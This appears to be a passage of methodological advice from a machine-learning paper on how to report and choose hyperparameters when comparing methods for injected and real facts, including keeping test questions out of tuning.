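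Researchers should list the settings they tried for each method and explain how they chose among them. If the best step size was the largest one tested, they should try larger ones. Those comparing injected and real facts need to search separately for each, because settings chosen on one can fail on the other. Chew and colleagues chose settings using only the training questions and kept the test questions for the final scores, which prevents a method from looking better just because it was tuned on the test.
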